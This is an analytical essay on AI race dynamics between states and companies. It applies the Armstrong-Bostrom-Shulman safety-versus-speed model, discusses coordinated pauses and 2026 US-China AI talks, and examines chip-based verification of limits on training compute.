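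Fast spread within a country has the opposite effect. In Clark's account of the RAND study, the danger of preventive attack is higher if a state can move new AI into its economy and armed forces very quickly, because the balance of power shifts before anyone can respond. Stability is therefore greatest when a technology spreads quickly between states but moves slowly from the laboratory to the armed forces. AI might follow the reverse pattern if a closed model speeds up its owner's weapons research while the published models that others can copy stay months behind.

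Copying also gives governments more projects to watch. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries. Most had no chance of reaching the frontier first, but better algorithms and cheaper training make more of them worth watching. If each of three powers had two serious projects instead of one, the number of yearly judgements in the table would rise from 6 to 12, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 47% to 72%.

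Fast copying also makes an attack on a model less effective. Suppose saboteurs destroy every copy of a leading company's model but leave its chips and staff intact. If the best open-weight model is six months behind, the company can restart from that and lose at most about six months of work at its earlier pace. It could lose far less if it had hidden a backup. Destroying the data centre and its chips would cause a longer delay. Fast copying therefore gives an attacker more reason to strike physical targets, which are most likely to bring retaliation.

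The leader's motive to preserve its monopoly, which worries Burdette and Demelash most, may even grow because the leader has little time to use its advantage. But it would have to disable every project able to copy the technology, and if there are many, a limited campaign is unlikely to succeed. That may discourage the leader from attacking, or persuade it that only a much larger war would be enough.

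MAIM would work best against a few large projects whose results spread slowly, as those of the early nuclear programmes did. It is usually less necessary when rivals can copy quickly. The exception is when one project advances faster than rivals can copy it, for instance if an AI begins to improve itself within a closed laboratory. A six-month lag could then give one state a decisive lead, and its rivals might have only weeks to notice, agree on what they were seeing and decide whether to attack.

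## Safety and restraint in an AI race with two competitors or many

A developer that hurries to build a powerful AI system before its rivals may skip tests that would have shown the system to be dangerous. Its rivals then have a reason to skip them too, and an accident by any one developer could harm everyone. Unlike preventive war, this danger does not require anyone to attack. Its size depends on how many competitors there are, how close they are in ability, and how much each of them minds losing.

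### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

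A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The value of *m* determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution adds at most 1 to its score. That rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does if they range from 0 to 0.5.

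Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the equilibrium, suppose one team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount *h*.

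1. The cut changes the result only if the team's capability is just below that of its best rival, by less than *h*. The chance of this is *h*/*m*, however many rivals there are.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, because its AI works with that probability. A rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains *seh*/*m* on average.
3. If the team was going to win anyway, it has added *h* to the risk of disaster. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so it loses *h*/*n* on average.
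4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *m*/(*ne*), or 1 if that figure is larger than 1.

The paper gives the same result, using µ instead of *m*. With *n* teams, the risk of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*ne*). If *m* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less reason to be careful. A team gains as much from cutting corners on safety against four rivals as against one, but with four it is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster.

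The teams in this model are developers, so two AI powers can have many teams between them. If each power had five companies, and all of them competed with the same enmity, there would be ten teams and a 90% risk. Merging each power's companies into one national project would reduce the risk to 50%, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers. But companies in the same country probably mind losing to each other less than rival governments do, so treating all ten alike overstates the danger. And if a government merged its companies, its rival might think it was preparing to seek dominance, which would raise enmity (*e*).

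### What fast copying does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues did not write about the spread of technology, so applying their model to it is an interpretation. Fast copying narrows the gaps between competitors, which corresponds to a lower *m*. If *m* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 75%, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide the race.

Fast copying may also make coming second less harmful, because the loser can have the same capability a few months later. That corresponds to a lower *e*, which reduces the risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give some support for this reading of *e* in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They note that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the new technology would give the winner a large advantage. Copying shortens that advantage, though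 it doesn't reduce old rivalries.

| | *m* | *e* | Risk with two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copying | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Gaps halve | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Gaps halve, and losing matters half as much | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Gaps halve, and losing matters a quarter as much | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 60% |

Only the ratio of *m* to *e* matters here, so fast copying makes the race safer only if it reduces the harm from losing proportionally more than it reduces the gaps. The zero in the last row is unrealistic, since even the most careful project can fail.

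For ordinary improvements, the harm from losing may well fall faster. A company whose rival releases a better programming model first loses some customers for a few months. But if developers think the next system will improve itself inside a closed laboratory, none of them expects to copy the decisive step in time, so *e* stays near 1. Earlier copying will have kept them close to each other, so *m* is low. This combination, shown in the second row of the table, is the most dangerous one listed.

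*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, uses a related model but gets a different result for narrow gaps. In it, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up. A state that is behind may use a risky technology because it has no other way to compete, and it has less need to do so once it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out because each team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends. A narrow gap is therefore probably most dangerous just before a decisive step, and less dangerous in a long competition where the runner-up will get another chance.

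### What the competitors know about each other

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' takes more risks if it is weak. In the model, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *x* is its capability, *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the level of enmity between them. A strong team can be more careful because it is likely to win anyway.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and it would, because it prefers even a 20% chance of a working AI to a rival's victory, which it values at zero. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.3, so that the second team could win only by taking no precautions at all. In general, the leader's safety is its lead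 divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the resulting risks for *m* = 1.

| What each team knows | *e* = 1: two teams | Three | Five | *e* = 0.5: two teams | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 83% | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 83% | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The risk is lowest throughout when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners will help it. Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on enmity. At *e* = 0.5, knowing both reduces the risk. At *e* = 1, it makes no difference in the table, but if ability matters more (*m* = 2), it raises the risk with two teams from 33% to 42%.

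Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *m* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. But the risk is already small with two teams, so this exception adds little to the case for many competitors.

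### When luck helps decide the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win sometimes. They modelled two states and gave the race a *decisiveness*, *D*, which sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*D* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *D* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. As *D* grows without limit, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the older model.

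Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck largely determines the winner, a state gives up little safety because it would gain little by doing so.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were fairly sure they could build a bomb and knew roughly how long it would take. The United States then spent heavily and worked in secret. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this was improbable, but some scientists stayed worried until the test was over. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered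 the war in December 1941, which would explain the haste and secrecy just as well.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that information can make a race safer or more dangerous. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to compete and both can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, letting both states know everything is the more dangerous case only if *D* is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

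Two missile-age examples show how accurate information about a rival could prevent a race or speed one up. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, though they were not. The American air force believed its country was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented a race. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, accurately showed the Americans that their rival was slightly ahead. They sped up their own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. These cases illustrate the model's logic more than they test it, because the model is about accidents during development, while the danger in the missile race was mainly a larger arsenal.

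In 2026, AI competitors have only partial knowledge of each other's capabilities. Anyone can test a released model, but developers keep their best models private for a time. Public tests show that several American companies are very close to each other, while the best Chinese models trail by about six months. In the race model, the American companies are therefore most tempted to cut corners when competing with each other, unless much greater hostility between the American and Chinese governments outweighs the wider gap.

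The runner-up's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this by splitting responsibility for overall safety between the winner and the loser. With *m* and *e* at 1, no information and no luck, their formula gives a 50% risk, as before, if only the winner's precautions matter, and 75% if both sides' precautions matter equally. The risk is higher in the second case because each state gets only half the benefit of its own caution, so it chooses half as much.

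Applying this to fast copying is again an interpretation. Where rivals copy within months, several developers run systems of nearly the same strength, and a failure in any of them could do widespread harm. If a developer publishes its model's weights, users who remove the safeguards can also cause harm. Fast copying therefore spreads responsibility for safety across many more developers and users, which weakens each one's reason to be careful.

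In an extension of the model, a state that cares about avoiding disasters reduces its own safety in response to a rival that cares less. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate this lack of care with autocracies, arguing that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. But conduct in war is weak evidence of how carefully a country's AI laboratories will work.

### How long two leaders can pause

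Competitors who understand this might agree to slow down together, but the agreement has to account for developers outside it. Suppose two leaders stop improving their systems for 12 months, while a third developer that is four months behind keeps its pace. The third developer catches up after four months and is eight months ahead when the pause ends.

If the third developer advances by copying the leaders, it can still spend the first four months catching up with what they have already built, but after that it has nothing left to copy. A developer with some research of its own falls between these cases. In the table, such a developer is assumed to continue at a quarter of its earlier pace once it has caught up, and leads are measured in months of normal progress.

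| Length of pause | Third developer keeps its full pace | It continues at a quarter of its pace after catching up | It can only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 1 month behind | 1 month behind |
| 6 months | 2 months ahead | 2 weeks ahead | Level |
| 12 months | 8 months ahead | 2 months ahead | Level |
| 24 months | 20 months ahead | 5 months ahead | Level |

The leaders risk losing their lead in any pause longer than four months, but they do not risk falling behind if everyone else depends on copying them. They can also slow a copier during the pause by keeping unreleased models and methods secret.

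Who pauses matters more than exactly how far behind the next developer is. If only two American companies paused, the third developer could be another American company a few weeks behind or a Chinese company six months behind, both of which do their own research. If the United States and China both paused all their companies, the remaining developers would be much weaker and would lose the Chinese open-weight models that many of them rely on. A long pause is therefore more feasible with only two AI powers, provided both take part.

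Every additional power makes an agreement more fragile. If each member has a 90% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the chance that all do is 81% with two members, 73% with three and 59% with five. Their choices are probably not independent, because one member's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat too, while its visible restraint may encourage them to comply.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress in an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

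One reason they began with evaluators is that a company can admit them without losing much time, so it can do this before its rivals agree to anything. A company that slows down alone loses more ground. If the American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lag would disappear in a year. If the Chinese companies depended heavily on copying, they would slow down too, but several of them dispute that they do, and an American company deciding whether to slow down cannot easily check.

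Evaluators could also help indirectly by confirming that a developer's rivals still run their safety tests, since in the race model a developer cuts corners because it expects others to. But an evaluator who publicly reports how close two companies are could lead them to cut more corners if the race is decisive.

### The American-Chinese talks

Governments have wider reach than companies because they can bind all the developers on their territory. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said the talks would start by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi had told Trump that their countries should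 work together to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

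These measures are useful, and the race model suggests why the two governments could agree on them. A better test lets a developer be more careful without falling as far behind. Sharing a test also reveals little about what a government's own models can do. But a government that sends an alert about an accident may reveal a capability its rival did not know about. It may therefore delay the report or leave things out in the cases where the channel is most valuable.

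None of this limits the speed of development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he went further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, declaring that the United States would not permit what he called globalist regulation of AI. Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

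Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Xi again asked for coordination on the risks of AI, and the Chinese account of the meeting records a promise of more cooperation. The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which appeared before the American government had published its own account. Veja expected officials to settle the details of the alert channel within days.

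Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had issued its new rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the race model, the rule has two opposite effects. If it works, it widens the gap between the two countries, which makes the race safer. It also shows China that the United States means to keep the technology from it, which makes losing look worse. American officials were asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to slow it down, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a proposal to limit training was another way to slow China down.

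### The summit of three powers

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The three agreed to a four-point declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which does not mention AI. They called for reform of the United Nations, promised more refined oil products, and warned international courts not to abuse their jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

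Trump had wanted his summit with Putin and Xi to lead to denuclearisation. Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026) noted that the leaders did not agree on any reductions or a timetable for negotiations. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) did not expect the summit to change the disputes over Ukraine, Iran, trade or AI.

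Russia was included in the nuclear talks because no nuclear agreement means much without it. The AI talks included only the United States and China. Russia's absence mattered little because it has no frontier developer that could take the lead during a pause. If Europe or India became a third AI power, talks between the United States and China would no longer be enough.

The two-power talks produced an exchange of information, and the three-power summit produced a promise to talk about nuclear risks. Neither required anyone to give anything up, so they don't show whether rivals can restrain themselves, or whether two powers agree more easily than three.

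The nuclear record suggests what a real limit on AI would require. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Whether it holds depends partly on the gap between them, because a laggard that has nearly caught up gives up a real chance of winning and will want more in return. In 2026 the American government was offering China methods for testing models while withholding chips.

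### Checking limits through the chips

A government that agreed to a limit on AI training would want to know that other governments were keeping to it. It could ask for inspections, but an inspector who saw a laboratory's code and data could steal them. Under a proposal called *hardware-enabled guarantees*, chips would record or restrict what they do, so that a state could prove it had kept to the limit without revealing its models.

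In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues describe a system in which a small extra processor sits beside each AI chip and monitors its work. A sealed enclosure protects both from tampering, and the design is open so that every government can examine it for hidden functions. The system might be used to limit the size of training runs.

1. Each state declares its AI chips, and inspectors attach or check the sealed processors.
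2. The processor counts the calculations its chip performs and notes which other chips it exchanges data with, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together.
3. It signs this record with a secret key that only it holds, so nobody can forge the record without breaking into the enclosure.
4. The other states, or a common inspectorate, add up the records and see whether any linked group of chips has exceeded the limit.
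5. In a stricter version, the processor stops the chip from continuing once the limit is reached, unless the agreed parties sign a permit.

A common inspectorate would help most when an agreement has many members. If five states each inspected all the others, they would need 20 sets of inspections, while an inspectorate that all five trusted would need 5.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a state has a million declared chips and uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance of including at least one used in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A sample of 300 works equally well if the state has ten million chips and uses 1% of them.

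An Nvidia H100 in a well-run project does roughly 1.3 × 10²² calculations a year. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, somewhat more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, would therefore need about 8,000 of them for a year, so ten thousand chips is a realistic number. Such a run would be hard to complete unnoticed on declared chips.

### What remains unsolved

Undeclared chips are the most obvious gap. Companies have already bought millions of AI chips without sealed processors, and smugglers have moved some across borders. A state could set aside 8,000 before the agreement began. Inspectors would have to account for chips already made as well as new ones. This is easier for recent models from one or two manufacturers than for chips that a state makes itself.

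No one has shown that an enclosure can protect a chip from a determined government. Bank cards and games consoles have to resist criminals with limited time and money, but a state that owns the chips can take thousands of samples apart in its own laboratories and needs to succeed only once. Seals that show tampering are easier to build than seals that prevent it, but they help only if inspectors keep returning to check them.

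Governments would also have to trust the chip's maker. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, and a processor that can stop a chip for exceeding a limit could in principle stop it for other reasons. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied building. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other countries a further reason to worry about an American off switch. An open design addresses part of this concern, but a buyer must still check that the chip matches the published design, which is difficult when the circuits are a few nanometres wide.

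A limit on training computation also becomes less effective as methods improve. If DeepSeek matched an eight-month-old American model with about a seventh of the computation, as the estimates suggest, a limit just low enough to prevent a dangerous system one year might permit it the next. The members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each revision would reopen the question of who gains from it. Developers can also improve models after training by having them reason for longer or work in groups, which looks much like ordinary use. Once a dangerous model exists, it can run on a few chips that no limit on training would cover.

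Finally, someone has to act when a state cheats. With two powers, the response is fairly clear: the other can resume its own development, and fear of this may deter both from cheating. With five, the other four have to agree that the evidence is good enough and that they will all share the burden of responding. Even if they could detect every violation, Fearon's commitment problem would remain, because a state that has openly broken the limit and gained six months cannot give back what it has learned.
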